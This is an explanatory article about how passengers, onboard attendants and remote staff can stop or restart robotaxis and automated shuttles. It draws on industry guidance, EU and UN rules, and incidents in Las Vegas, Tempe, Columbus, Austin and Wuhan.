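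The passenger's signal works as a stop command, although the paper calls it a "request", because the vehicle has to start stopping "immediately" and without anybody's consent. The vehicle chooses only whether to stop at the roadside or in the lane. The paper doesn't define "immediately" in seconds, so developers have to set their own limit. Five seconds of looking for a gap at the kerb would be short enough, but a minute would be too long.

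As in a robot cell, the person who stops a robotaxi isn't allowed to restart it. This protects a passenger who has climbed out and is standing by the bumper, but only if the operator can see them on a camera.

The consortium presumed that any use of the button outside an emergency was misuse or abuse. Misuse comes from not understanding the system, while abuse means deliberately defeating its safeguards. To discourage both, the paper suggests warning labels, careful placement, and a control that takes two separate motions to activate. It adds that companies may eventually need policies like those for emergency stops on trains.

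Each of these deterrents can also slow down someone with a good reason to press the button. A passenger with limited use of their hands may be unable to operate a two-motion control, and the paper recommends that developers consider passengers with disabilities. It leaves the best combination of deterrents to further research.

Its advice on feedback is easier to follow. The vehicle should show at once that it has registered the press, by slowing down or announcing that it is about to stop. On the London Underground train at Holland Park, passengers who thought there was little or no response to the alarm climbed out between the carriages. A robotaxi passenger who gets no response may well try to open the door.

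### A stop button, an emergency call or both

A year later, a second industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, made a looser recommendation. Its *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* (2020) advises that every robotaxi offer an emergency stop, an emergency call, or both. It acknowledges that the industry had not agreed on how to balance passengers' control against the risk of unexpected results in traffic.

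The group's director, Edward Straub, explained the two features in WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The emergency stop commands the vehicle to make a controlled stop, and the fleet's staff may then restart it. The emergency call connects the passenger to those staff, who can reroute the vehicle or have it pull over.

The 2019 paper proposed requiring an emergency stop in every vehicle and allowing other methods only as additions. Under the 2020 recommendation, a company can leave out the emergency stop if passengers can call staff. Those passengers can ask a staff member to act, but they cannot command the vehicle to stop themselves.

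A call lets the person who answers find out what is wrong. A passenger with chest pains, for example, may be better off continuing to meet an ambulance than stopping between two junctions. But a call takes time and requires a working data link. The passenger must also be able to speak freely, and someone threatened by another passenger may not be able to.

Straub compared the two features to the stop and call buttons in a lift, where riders neither control nor supervise the machine but can still halt it or get help. The comparison describes the passenger's role well but the danger of stopping less well, because a stopped car, unlike a stopped lift, has traffic coming up behind it.

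He also pointed out that passengers may have emergencies unrelated to the vehicle's driving. This is probably the best argument for giving them some way to stop the vehicle, since an ADS could drive perfectly and still fail to detect that a passenger is choking. The 2019 paper mentions cabin sensors that might detect some dangers and stop the vehicle without anyone pressing a button, but a passenger will often know first.

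### What passengers can press

The main stop control in a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is a button labelled "Pull over". According to Waymo's *In-car features*, the button is in the phone app and among the cabin preferences on the car's screen. When a rider presses it, the car looks for a safe spot to stop, unless the rider cancels, and a member of Waymo's support staff may call in to check that everything is all right. This is a stop request, because the car decides when and where to stop and the description sets no time limit.

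A different version of Waymo's *In-car features* describes the button as directly on the passenger screen. The extra menu in the other version would matter to a passenger in a cabin filling with smoke, though it hardly matters to one who just wants to get out early.

In emergencies, Waymo relies mainly on people. Riders can reach support staff from the car's screen or the app. Waymo's *Contact Support* advises anyone who can't get through to keep a phone handy so staff can call them. Waymo tells riders who feel threatened to call 911 immediately, and says the car may stay where it is until police arrive.

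A threatened rider may want the car to leave rather than stay put. In Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, a Waymo spokesperson said that riders could also change their destination in the app, which would change the car's course. That could get them away from people on the pavement, but it won't do much if somebody is standing in front of the car.

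Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a vehicle with four seats in two facing rows. Its *Rider Manual* (2025) shows a touchscreen beside each seat and an "Emergency Call Button" above each row. *Zoox accessibility and the curb*, by the accessibility company Evinced, reports that a blind rider set off a call with the light pressure of her fingers as she read the emergency button's label, the only Braille label in the cabin. Her group explained what had happened, and the support staff asked them not to press the button again unless there was an emergency.

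The mistake led only to a short conversation. If such a light touch had stopped the car in traffic, it could have caused a collision, which is a reason to prefer the call. Putting Braille beside the button instead of on it would also help, because a blind rider could then find the button without triggering it.

*Keeping our ridehail platform safe*, from Waymo's early rival Cruise, describes a physical "END RIDE" button for riders. Like the company's app, the button only sent the car a request to pull over, but a physical button is easier to find in a panic than a menu item.

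*Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (Anderson, Klauer and colleagues, 2026), a recent US government report, describes a study of how 42 people behaved as passengers in a conventional car and two driverless concept vehicles. Following the 2020 guidance, the researchers put a physical "Request Stop" button beside the tablet at each seat. Pressing it would bring the vehicle to a controlled stop. They left out the emergency call because a researcher posing as another passenger was aboard to deal with any trouble.

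A ride could start only when all the doors were shut and every passenger had buckled in and pressed a start button. Any passenger could stop it with one press. Similarly, one action stops a factory robot, but several conditions must be met before it starts.

The results cover seat belts and seating. The study did not test emergency stopping, so it did not measure how quickly a frightened passenger would find the button or how often passengers would press it by mistake. Anderson and colleagues also relied on an earlier assumption that everyone aboard would be competent, meaning responsible for their own safety.

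| Control | Where it is | What a press does | Request or command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's "Pull over" | Phone app and in-car screen | The car looks for a safe spot, and the rider can cancel | Request |
| Waymo's "Support" | Phone app and in-car screen | Connects the rider to staff | Neither, though staff may act |
| Zoox's "Emergency Call Button" | Above each row of seats | Calls support staff | Neither, though staff may act |
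| Cruise's "END RIDE", now historical | A physical button, with the same function in the app | Asked the car to pull over | Request |
| "Request Stop" in the study by Anderson and colleagues | Beside each tablet | Brings the vehicle to a controlled stop | Command |

Only one of the controls gives the car a command, and it is also the only one with "request" in its name. Passengers can't be expected to work this out from the label, so it would help if the button or the screen showed what the car was about to do, such as "stopping here now" or "looking for a place to stop".

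The controls also differ in what they need to work. A button in an app doesn't work if the phone has no signal or a flat battery. A button in the car could signal the car's own computer directly and work in a tunnel or an underground car park. An emergency call needs a connection, so if a vehicle offers only a call, its passengers are without help when the connection fails, unless the vehicle responds to the failure by itself.

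### Smoke on the motorway

Suppose a robotaxi is in the inside lane of a motorway at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, when a passenger notices smoke coming from under a seat. The next exit is 3 km ahead, and a lay-by is 400 metres beyond it, on a road where the car can drive at 50 km/h. The car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, normally the highest rate to aim for in a minimal risk manoeuvre under the European Commission's 2022 regulation.

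| Response | Time until the car has stopped | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 7.5 seconds | About 110 metres |
| Spend 5 seconds moving onto the hard shoulder, then brake | 12.5 seconds | About 260 metres |
| Leave at the exit and stop in the lay-by | A little over 2 minutes | 3.4 km |

If the hard shoulder is clear, it is by far the best place to stop. Stopping there takes five seconds longer than stopping in the lane, and the passengers can get out on the side away from the traffic. The 2019 paper's order of preference, which puts the roadside first, is right in this case.

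On a stretch without a hard shoulder, a robotaxi can stop in its lane in seven and a half seconds or take two minutes to reach a place where it can pull over. Stopping in the lane endangers people in other cars as well as the passengers. A driver following two seconds behind is 60 metres back. If that driver takes a second and a half to react and then brakes as hard as the robotaxi, the two cars end up 15 metres apart. A driver who takes two and a half seconds to react has to brake harder than the robotaxi to avoid hitting it. Once the robotaxi has stopped, every approaching driver has to notice it in time, and its passengers may be trying to cross a live lane on foot.

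Even so, if there are flames in the cabin, the car should probably stop in the lane, because its passengers can't move to another carriage as they could on a train. If there is only a faint smell of burning, possibly from a lorry in front, it is probably better to drive to the exit. The same is true if a passenger feels ill, since an ambulance can reach the lay-by more easily.

The car can't tell from a single press which of these cases applies. A member of staff could find out by asking, but the car would travel another 600 metres if the passenger took 20 seconds to get through and explain. One solution would be for the press to start the stop and open the voice link at the same time. The car would head for the shoulder, or begin to slow if there wasn't one. A member of staff who heard that the trouble was minor could then send the car on to the exit. If nobody answered, the stop would go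 ahead, as it does on a European train when the driver doesn't respond to an alarm.

### Whether a passenger may cancel

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium left open for later research whether passengers should be able to cancel an emergency stop once it has begun. The answer was to depend on the risk that the stop itself creates for passengers and other people on the road.

It makes sense to cancel a stop early. If someone leans on the button by accident on the motorway, the car is still doing about 80 km/h two seconds later and can easily rejoin the flow of traffic. After six seconds it has slowed to about 22 km/h, and drivers behind may already be swerving round it, so speeding up again could surprise them. Once the car is stationary, cancelling amounts to restarting it, which the 2019 paper leaves to the operator.

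A cancel button is risky at any speed. In one of the paper's examples, a passenger stops the car because another passenger is violent. The attacker could also reach the cancel button and undo the stop. Train passengers in Europe can't cancel an alarm they have set off, and the driver deals with it instead.

Waymo lets riders cancel a "Pull over", which seems right for an ordinary request because little is lost if a rider decides to stay aboard. For an emergency stop, it would be safer to let only staff cancel, after they have seen and heard what is happening in the cabin. If the link to the cabin was down, the car would still stop. Some needless stops would go ahead under this rule, but nobody in the cabin could cancel a victim's stop.

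### Two riders whose cars would not stop

In January 2025 a video spread of a Waymo circling a car park with a passenger, Mike Johns, inside. Smiley writes in *Going in circles*, a blog post that relies on other people's reports, that the "stop my ride" button seemingly didn't work and that Johns had to contact Waymo's support staff to get the car stopped.

Smiley asks why the buttons inside the car failed, and hopes that they don't depend on an internet connection. Such a dependence could explain the failure. The button could also have worked without the software being able to act on it. A pull-over request requires the car to plan a route to a safe spot, and a car that is driving in circles may be unable to plan any route. Johns could also have misunderstood what the button did. The public account doesn't include enough detail to determine which explanation is correct.

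If a stop button only sends a request to the driving software, the passenger relies on that software to stop the car even when the software has failed. Microsoft's factory rules avoid this problem by requiring a robot's emergency stop to be independent of its protective stop. A robotaxi could have a separate circuit that applies the brakes. It couldn't steer the car to a hard shoulder, so it would be a poor first choice at 108 km/h, but in a car park it would stop the car within a few metres without harming anyone.

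Smiley also argues that remote monitoring should detect a circling car. That seems a modest request, and a passenger shouldn't have to be the first to report the problem.

The broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson had a different problem in a Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot brake. Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* summarises his newspaper column about two bookings in Texas. The first car waited round the corner from the pick-up point and never moved, while its onboard assistant said that it was moving. The second, according to Clarkson, ran red lights and braked hard for obstacles that weren't there. It then drove past his destination, telling him that it was searching for a safe place to pull over, and passed several places that he thought were suitable.

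Clarkson may have been wrong about some of the gaps at the kerb. A gap can be a bus stop or a driveway, and a cyclist may be coming up behind where a passenger can't see. But a passenger whose car has just run a red light has little reason to trust it to choose where to park. The car had reached the end of the trip, so his account is evidence of how it searched for a stopping place, not of what happens when a passenger presses a stop control.

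However, a "Pull over" button starts the same kind of search, and if that search has no limit, it can amount to refusing the request. In 30 seconds at 40 km/h, a car travels about 330 metres and passes many gaps. A sensible rule for city streets might let the car search for 30 seconds and then offer to stop in the lane. Passengers could accept if they were frightened, or decline if they only wanted a convenient kerb.

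Both stories come from single riders, as Potter notes of Clarkson's. Trackers cited in the same article estimated that Tesla had about 1,300 robotaxis registered in Texas in mid-November 2026. Neither case shows how often passengers fail to get a car to stop.

### What European law gives the passenger

The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires the automated driving system to give occupants "means to request a minimal risk manoeuvre to stop the fully automated vehicle". In an emergency, automatic doors must also unlock by themselves when it is safe.

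Some requirements apply only if the manufacturer's safety plan includes a remote operator. The vehicle must have an audiovisual link for occupants to call the operator, and cameras showing the cabin and the surroundings. The operator must also be able to open a powered door remotely.

A European manufacturer must fit a stop control, and needs a call function only if it uses remote operators. This is nearly the reverse of the 2020 industry guidance, under which an American company could fit a call function and no stop control.

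The European control is still a stop request. The regulation requires the vehicle, among other things, to halt "in the safest possible place", but sets no deadline for starting the manoeuvre and no limit on how far the vehicle may travel. On a motorway without a hard shoulder, a manufacturer could argue that the safest possible place was the lay-by beyond the exit, which would often be true, but not if the cabin were on fire.

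Employees can do little more than passengers. An on-board operator may "request the ADS to start an MRM" (a minimal risk manoeuvre), and a remote operator may do so if it is safe. Both may also deactivate the ADS, but it must keep driving while they intervene. Deactivating it in motion is hard to reconcile with that requirement, so the power seems to be meant for a stationary vehicle.

How hard the vehicle brakes depends partly on whether its passengers are seated and belted. In normal driving, a shuttle with standing or unbelted passengers should keep its combined acceleration to 2.4 metres per second squared. At that rate it needs about 40 metres to stop from 50 km/h, compared with 24 metres at the higher rate for a minimal risk manoeuvre. The shuttle can exceed the lower limit in an emergency, so a passenger who requests a stop then may cause others to lose their footing.

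The regulation requires the ADS to log the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, the moment the vehicle stops, and any input from a remote operator, but not a passenger's request to stop. If the request leads to a manoeuvre, the log should give the reason. If the vehicle ignores the request, the required records need not show that anyone made one. After a ride like Johns's, investigators would first want to know whether the car had received the signal, so a manufacturer would do well to log every press.

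The rules are different for cars that park themselves. In 2026 the European Commission added tests for automated parking systems, which may travel at no more than 30 km/h. One test checks that a person inside can override the system or switch it off by using the driving controls. What the car does next depends on the manufacturer's declared strategy. If the car has stopped in a minimal risk condition, a driver may switch it to manual and drive it away. The person inside may therefore restart the car, which robotaxi passengers may never do under the 2022 rules. This difference is reasonable because the person in a self-parking car can drive it and has the controls to do so.

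### The United Nations rules

The regulation that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 has two parallel versions, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. One is a technical regulation that countries write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, lets countries recognise each other's approvals, as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains. Both distinguish systems that need a person ready to take over the driving from systems that don't. A robotaxi uses the second kind, so its passenger has no duty to take over.

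Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the participating countries on July 30, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The regulation therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe, than on tests with fixed pass marks. For a stop control, this could suit the motorway problem better than a single time limit, because a manufacturer can explain why its car would behave differently in a car park and in a fast lane. But it also depends more on assessors, who have to notice if the safety case doesn't cover a passenger who needs to get out at once.

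The rules on what remote staff may do are less developed. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) counts 19 references to remote functions in the text, but only "remote termination" is defined. A proposed explanation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would give "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" the same meaning, which is help with tactical decisions while the ADS keeps driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group has listed remote assistance as a topic for later. Until the group addresses it, a passenger who presses an emergency call button may reach someone whose power to stop the car depends largely on the company and on national law.

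## Attendants and safety monitors aboard automated vehicles

Passengers may not know what a stop control does, and remote staff depend on a data link. A trained attendant aboard the vehicle avoids both problems. Besides permission to stop the vehicle, the attendant needs a control that deals with the danger at hand and can be reached within seconds, and must be watching when the danger appears.

### A shuttle that stopped in front of a reversing lorry

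On November 8, 2017, a driverless shuttle began carrying the public round a short loop in downtown Las Vegas. It was a Navya Arma, a small electric bus with no steering wheel or pedals, operated by the transport company Keolis. That day, with seven passengers and an attendant aboard, it came up behind a lorry that was reversing into an alley.

According to NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, the shuttle's sensors detected the lorry at 45 metres, and the shuttle began to slow at 30 metres. Its software was set to stop it 3 metres from any obstacle. Just before the shuttle stopped, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. The lorry kept coming, so the attendant and passengers waved, and the attendant hit the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the lorry's front tyre struck it, causing minor damage and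 no injuries.

The button switched off the motor and applied three types of brakes, but stopping couldn't protect the shuttle from a vehicle moving towards it. To steer the shuttle or sound its horn, the attendant needed the hand-held controller, which was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin. If he had been holding it, he would probably have had time to act. The shuttle could have backed up 5 metres at walking pace in about four seconds, if the road behind was clear, and sounding the horn would have been quicker.

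The horn might have been enough. The lorry driver told the NTSB that he knew the shuttle was automated and had assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. He had then turned to watch a pedestrian on the other side of the lorry. His account contradicts the suggestion in Smart Cities Dive (2020) that he didn't know the shuttle had no human driver and expected it to get out of his way.

The attendant said he had considered taking manual control but had very little time. He also said manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which was Keolis's policy too. Yet when Keolis sought permission to import the shuttle, it told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that trained staff would be able to take control if needed.

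The NTSB found that the collision happened mainly because the lorry driver reversed, expecting the shuttle to leave him enough room, and partly because the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. Keolis afterwards told attendants to take out the controller at the start of each trip and keep it available. This was an easy improvement, but attendants would also need to know when to use the controller. Reversing a bus in traffic with a hand-held controller could easily cause another collision, so a sensible rule might be to sound the horn first and move only if the way is clear.

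### Six seconds in Tempe

The attendant in Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat and could take over at once by braking, steering or accelerating. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. On the night of March 18, 2018, it hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing.

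The timings below come from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Attendant |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle; the car is doing 44 mph (71 km/h) | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
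| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | |
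| 0.02 | | Starts to steer, at 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

Each time the ADS changed the woman's classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane even as she walked steadily across the road. Uber also hadn't designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings, although its attendants routinely encountered them.

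#### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very rapid increase in braking. The automated driving system then waited one second, or until the attendant took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It would then brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

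Uber left emergency stops to the attendant because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. It had some grounds for concern about sudden stops. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. But the system was not designed to warn the attendant when she needed to brake.

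Removing the one-second wait would have made only a modest difference. Uber let braking increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so even if the ADS had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have hit the woman at roughly 35 mph. But police tests found that the car could slow at an average of about 9 metres per second squared on that road. If it had braked that hard from the same moment, it would have nearly stopped before reaching her.

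Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better because it could have recognised the danger earlier. Uber had disabled it whenever the ADS was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance, but they make it hard to defend disabling the braking without an equally capable replacement.

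#### Why the attendant did not brake

An attentive attendant would probably have had time to prevent the crash. The NTSB calculated that a driver who came out of the bend 3.9 seconds before impact could have stopped in time by starting to brake fully within 1.9 seconds. This slightly understates the time available, because it subtracts the full stopping time even though a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at full speed. The car was about 74 metres away and needed about 22 metres to stop, which left roughly 2.6 seconds to start braking. That is enough for a normal reaction and perhaps a brief glance away, but not for five seconds looking at a phone.

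The safety monitor's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

This was a serious breach of Uber's rules, and the NTSB gave the attendant's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak supervision and failure to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop checking a system that usually works. It reviewed research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. After completing this route in automated mode 73 times, the attendant had plenty of experience of the system working.

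Uber also had good reason to suspect that she wasn't the only attendant breaking its phone rule. It rarely checked the recordings from the cameras facing its attendants, usually doing so only after someone reported a problem, yet it caught 18 attendants breaking the rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. There is no evidence that it had checked this attendant's recordings before the crash, and it had given her a performance award a few months earlier.

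Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two employees in each car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a simpler tablet for the notes. This change allowed it to run more cars. The second employee couldn't brake from the passenger seat but could have shouted a warning, and having a colleague in the next seat makes an attendant less likely to watch television.

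When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited the time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system alerted the attendant and a supervisor if the attendant looked away for several seconds. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second wait and let its own system brake to make a crash less severe. It also cut the top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph.

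These changes are better than telling attendants to concentrate, because the car no longer depends on one person's attention. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the wait at the lower speed. This suggests that Uber could have tested at lower speeds until its system was good enough to brake on its own, though it doesn't show that the wait had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

Uber later abandoned its self-driving programme, but Maxwell (2026) reports in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* that it has returned to the business and that driverless tests are under way around San Francisco.

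### Passengers thrown from their seats

A sudden stop can injure passengers in an automated vehicle even at low speed. On February 20, 2020, an EasyMile shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, was pulling away from a stop at 7.1 mph (11.4 km/h) when it braked sharply. A 44-year-old woman slipped from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention, according to Smart Columbus' *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)*. The city had put its shuttles through 115 tests and exercises before launching the service earlier that month.

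An attendant was aboard, but the shuttle began the sudden stop on its own. Smart Columbus (2020) traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering. According to Smart Cities Dive, EasyMile called the stop "the safest response" and said that trams and underground trains sometimes brake more abruptly.

A similar injury had occurred earlier, in July 2019, when an EasyMile shuttle in Utah made an emergency stop that threw a 76-year-old passenger forward (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2020). Deseret News reported that he suffered "serious facial injuries" but was back at work the next day.

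Five days after the Columbus stop, NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states, according to Insurance Journal's *Self-Driving EasyMile Shuttles Suspended After Passenger Injury in Ohio* (2020). In May, the agency approved a plan for their return. Fox Business' *US agency lets self-driving shuttle resume carrying people* lists the plan's main measures, including a software update to prevent a repeat of the Columbus stop, seat belts, a ban on standing, warnings about sudden stops and more training for attendants.

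Most of these measures protect passengers during a sudden stop instead of preventing one. That seems right, since Smart Columbus expected its adjustments to reduce sudden stops but not eliminate them. Making the shuttles much slower to brake would have recreated the danger seen in Tempe. Seat belts also make an attendant's decision easier, because an attendant who fears throwing an elderly passenger to the floor may hesitate to press the button.

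The software could also brake less sharply when the danger is smaller. The European limit for normal driving with unbelted or standing passengers is 2.4 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate from 7.1 mph, a shuttle stops in about 2.1 metres. Braking three times as hard shortens that by about 1.4 metres. That could save a child who has run in front of the shuttle, but a slight steering error with nobody nearby would rarely justify braking so hard.

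### Tesla's monitors in the passenger seat

When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, its attendants, called safety monitors, sat in the front passenger seat, and nobody sat behind the wheel. The cars were ordinary Model Ys, so a monitor could reach the central touchscreen and, by leaning across, the steering wheel, but not the brake pedal.

A button can stop a car as well as a pedal can if pressing it commands a stop rather than requesting one. But a driver with a foot over the pedal can brake without looking down, while a monitor has to find the right spot on a touchscreen. If that takes an extra second at 45 mph, the car travels another 20 metres, nearly the distance the Volvo in Tempe needed to stop. A physical button under the monitor's hand would avoid much of this delay.

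A monitor in the passenger seat is better able to handle slower problems, such as a car that has blocked a junction or a passenger who feels ill. Uber's second employee also sat there, but a colleague was at the wheel. Tesla's monitor had to watch the road alone, with poorer controls than the attendant in Tempe. Moving the monitor away from the wheel also does nothing to prevent complacency.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced in January 2026 that the company had removed the monitors from its Austin robotaxis. Removing them from the whole fleet seems to have taken much longer. IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), citing The Verge and data from an independent tracking site, reported in August that the Austin service appeared to be fully driverless. Bonk (2026) also described this as only a possibility in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin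 unsupervised*.

On September 3, Tesla said that its robotaxis had driven more than a million miles without a monitor aboard, up from 380,000 in late July (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The cars had averaged about 100,000 miles a week in the six weeks since the previous update (Dow 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

This shows how quickly Tesla was expanding, but is little help in judging whether it was right to remove the monitors. American drivers travel tens of millions of miles for each fatal crash, so a million miles is too few to compare fatal crash rates. More useful evidence would be how often monitors had stopped the cars before Tesla removed them, and what would probably have happened if they hadn't. Those figures would still leave out any danger that a monitor failed to notice.

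A safety monitor would take up one of the two seats in Tesla's newer Cybercab and, without a wheel or pedals, would depend on whatever other controls Tesla provided, like the attendant in Las Vegas. *Elon Musk’s Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* (Curry, 2026) reports that Tesla was testing the car on public roads in Austin by July 2026. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that riders had logged 518 of the registered cars by late November, so the number in service is uncertain.

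Without a monitor aboard, only remote employees can help. Navya's control centre in Lyon could watch its Las Vegas shuttle live and could technically have driven it, but the company never did because the network delay made remote driving unsafe. Data links have improved since 2017, and staff can work much closer to the vehicle. Remote staff may be able to help a car that has already stopped, but a danger like the one in Tempe leaves them little time to notice and respond.

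## Who may restart stopped robotaxis in Wuhan and San Francisco

A robotaxi with no attendant aboard can stop by itself within seconds, but it may need someone miles away to get it moving again. This works when only a few cars need help at a time. Many cars needed help at once in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, China, in March 2026, and stationary robotaxis blocked traffic in both cities.

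### A hundred stationary cars in Wuhan

The Chinese internet company Baidu runs hundreds of robotaxis in Wuhan under the name Apollo Go, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. On the evening of March 31, many of them stopped in the road and could not move. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer who put the number at 100 or more. Some were stuck in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, and several rear-end collisions followed, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). The police reported no injuries.

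*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, from City News Service, includes accounts from two passengers, a woman named Zhou and a man named Lu. The table combines their accounts with the times in TechNode's report.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 8:30 p.m. | Zhou gets into a robotaxi, which repeatedly warns of a problem and advises her not to open the door |
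| More than 10 minutes later | Her car suddenly stops on an elevated road |
| 8:57 p.m. | The stoppages begin, according to the police |
| About 10:40 p.m. | Lu has spent nearly two hours in a car in the middle of the Third Ring Road |
| About 11 p.m. | Traffic officers and an Apollo Go driver reach Lu and escort him off the elevated road |
| Early hours of April 1 | The last stranded passengers are out |

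Zhou's approximate times suggest that her car stopped somewhat before 8:57 and that it kept driving for about ten minutes after the first warning. At 40 km/h, a car covers more than 6 km in that time, which would often be enough to leave an elevated road and park.

The SOS button in the cars called Apollo Go's staff. It worked for at least one passenger, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). The car turned a corner and stopped, and the screen displayed a message to stay inside with the seat belt fastened because staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the button. An agent answered within about 20 seconds, blamed a network fault, offered a refund and said the passenger could get out. The door opened normally and the passenger walked away.

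Lu had much more trouble. His video shows that calls to the number on the rear-seat screen repeatedly cut off automatically. ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a passenger, possibly Lu, who rang the company's hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered. When Lu got through, an agent promised to send a specialist. Lu waited nearly an hour, then called the police. Zhou got the same promise and waited an hour and a half until passing traffic officers rescued her, and Apollo Go still charged her the full fare.

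Lu gave a slightly different account to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. In that version, an automated voice gave a "network issue" as the reason after about half an hour, and the car pulled off the main carriageway once the SOS system finally responded. Both accounts could be true if the car moved to the side and Lu waited there for the police. In that case the car could still drive, and for much of the time it may only have lacked permission.

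An Apollo Go agent told City News Service that customer service could look into a problem only with a vehicle number, and claimed not to know about a wider failure. The agents seem to have treated each call as a single breakdown. Ten crews spending 15 minutes on each car would have needed two and a half hours to deal with 100 cars, not counting the drive through the traffic jam. A promise of five minutes was therefore worse than no estimate, because it encouraged people to wait when they might have called the police.

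### Why passengers stayed in cars whose doors opened

The police officer whom Reuters cites said that the doors could be opened, but that some passengers were reluctant to get out into heavy traffic. Lu had large lorries passing on both sides.

Walking across a lane 3.5 metres wide takes about two and a half seconds, and a lorry at 60 km/h travels more than 40 metres in that time. Lu would have had to judge a gap in traffic in the dark, perhaps more than once, and might then have been stranded on an elevated road with nowhere to walk. Staying inside was also dangerous, because other vehicles were running into stopped robotaxis.

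The on-screen advice to stay inside was probably right for the first few minutes on the ring road. It was less useful to the passenger whose car had stopped after turning a corner and who could walk away. The car's map shows which kind of road it is on, so its designers could vary the message. On an elevated road, the message might also include advice to call the police straight away, since they, unlike a customer service agent, can slow the traffic.

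By then, a stop button was useless to the passengers because they needed the car to move a few metres to the side. Nothing in their accounts suggests that they had a control for that.

### A lost connection as the likely cause

The police called the outage a "system failure" and did not elaborate. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that a communication breakdown between the cars and the company's central system was a more likely cause than a fault in the driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on ifeng, states as fact that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that this triggered a "minimal risk strategy", which made them stop where they were.

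This fits the network fault that staff and the automated voice mentioned to passengers. But the commentary gives no source for it, and according to FintecDaily, Baidu had not published the cause by early September.

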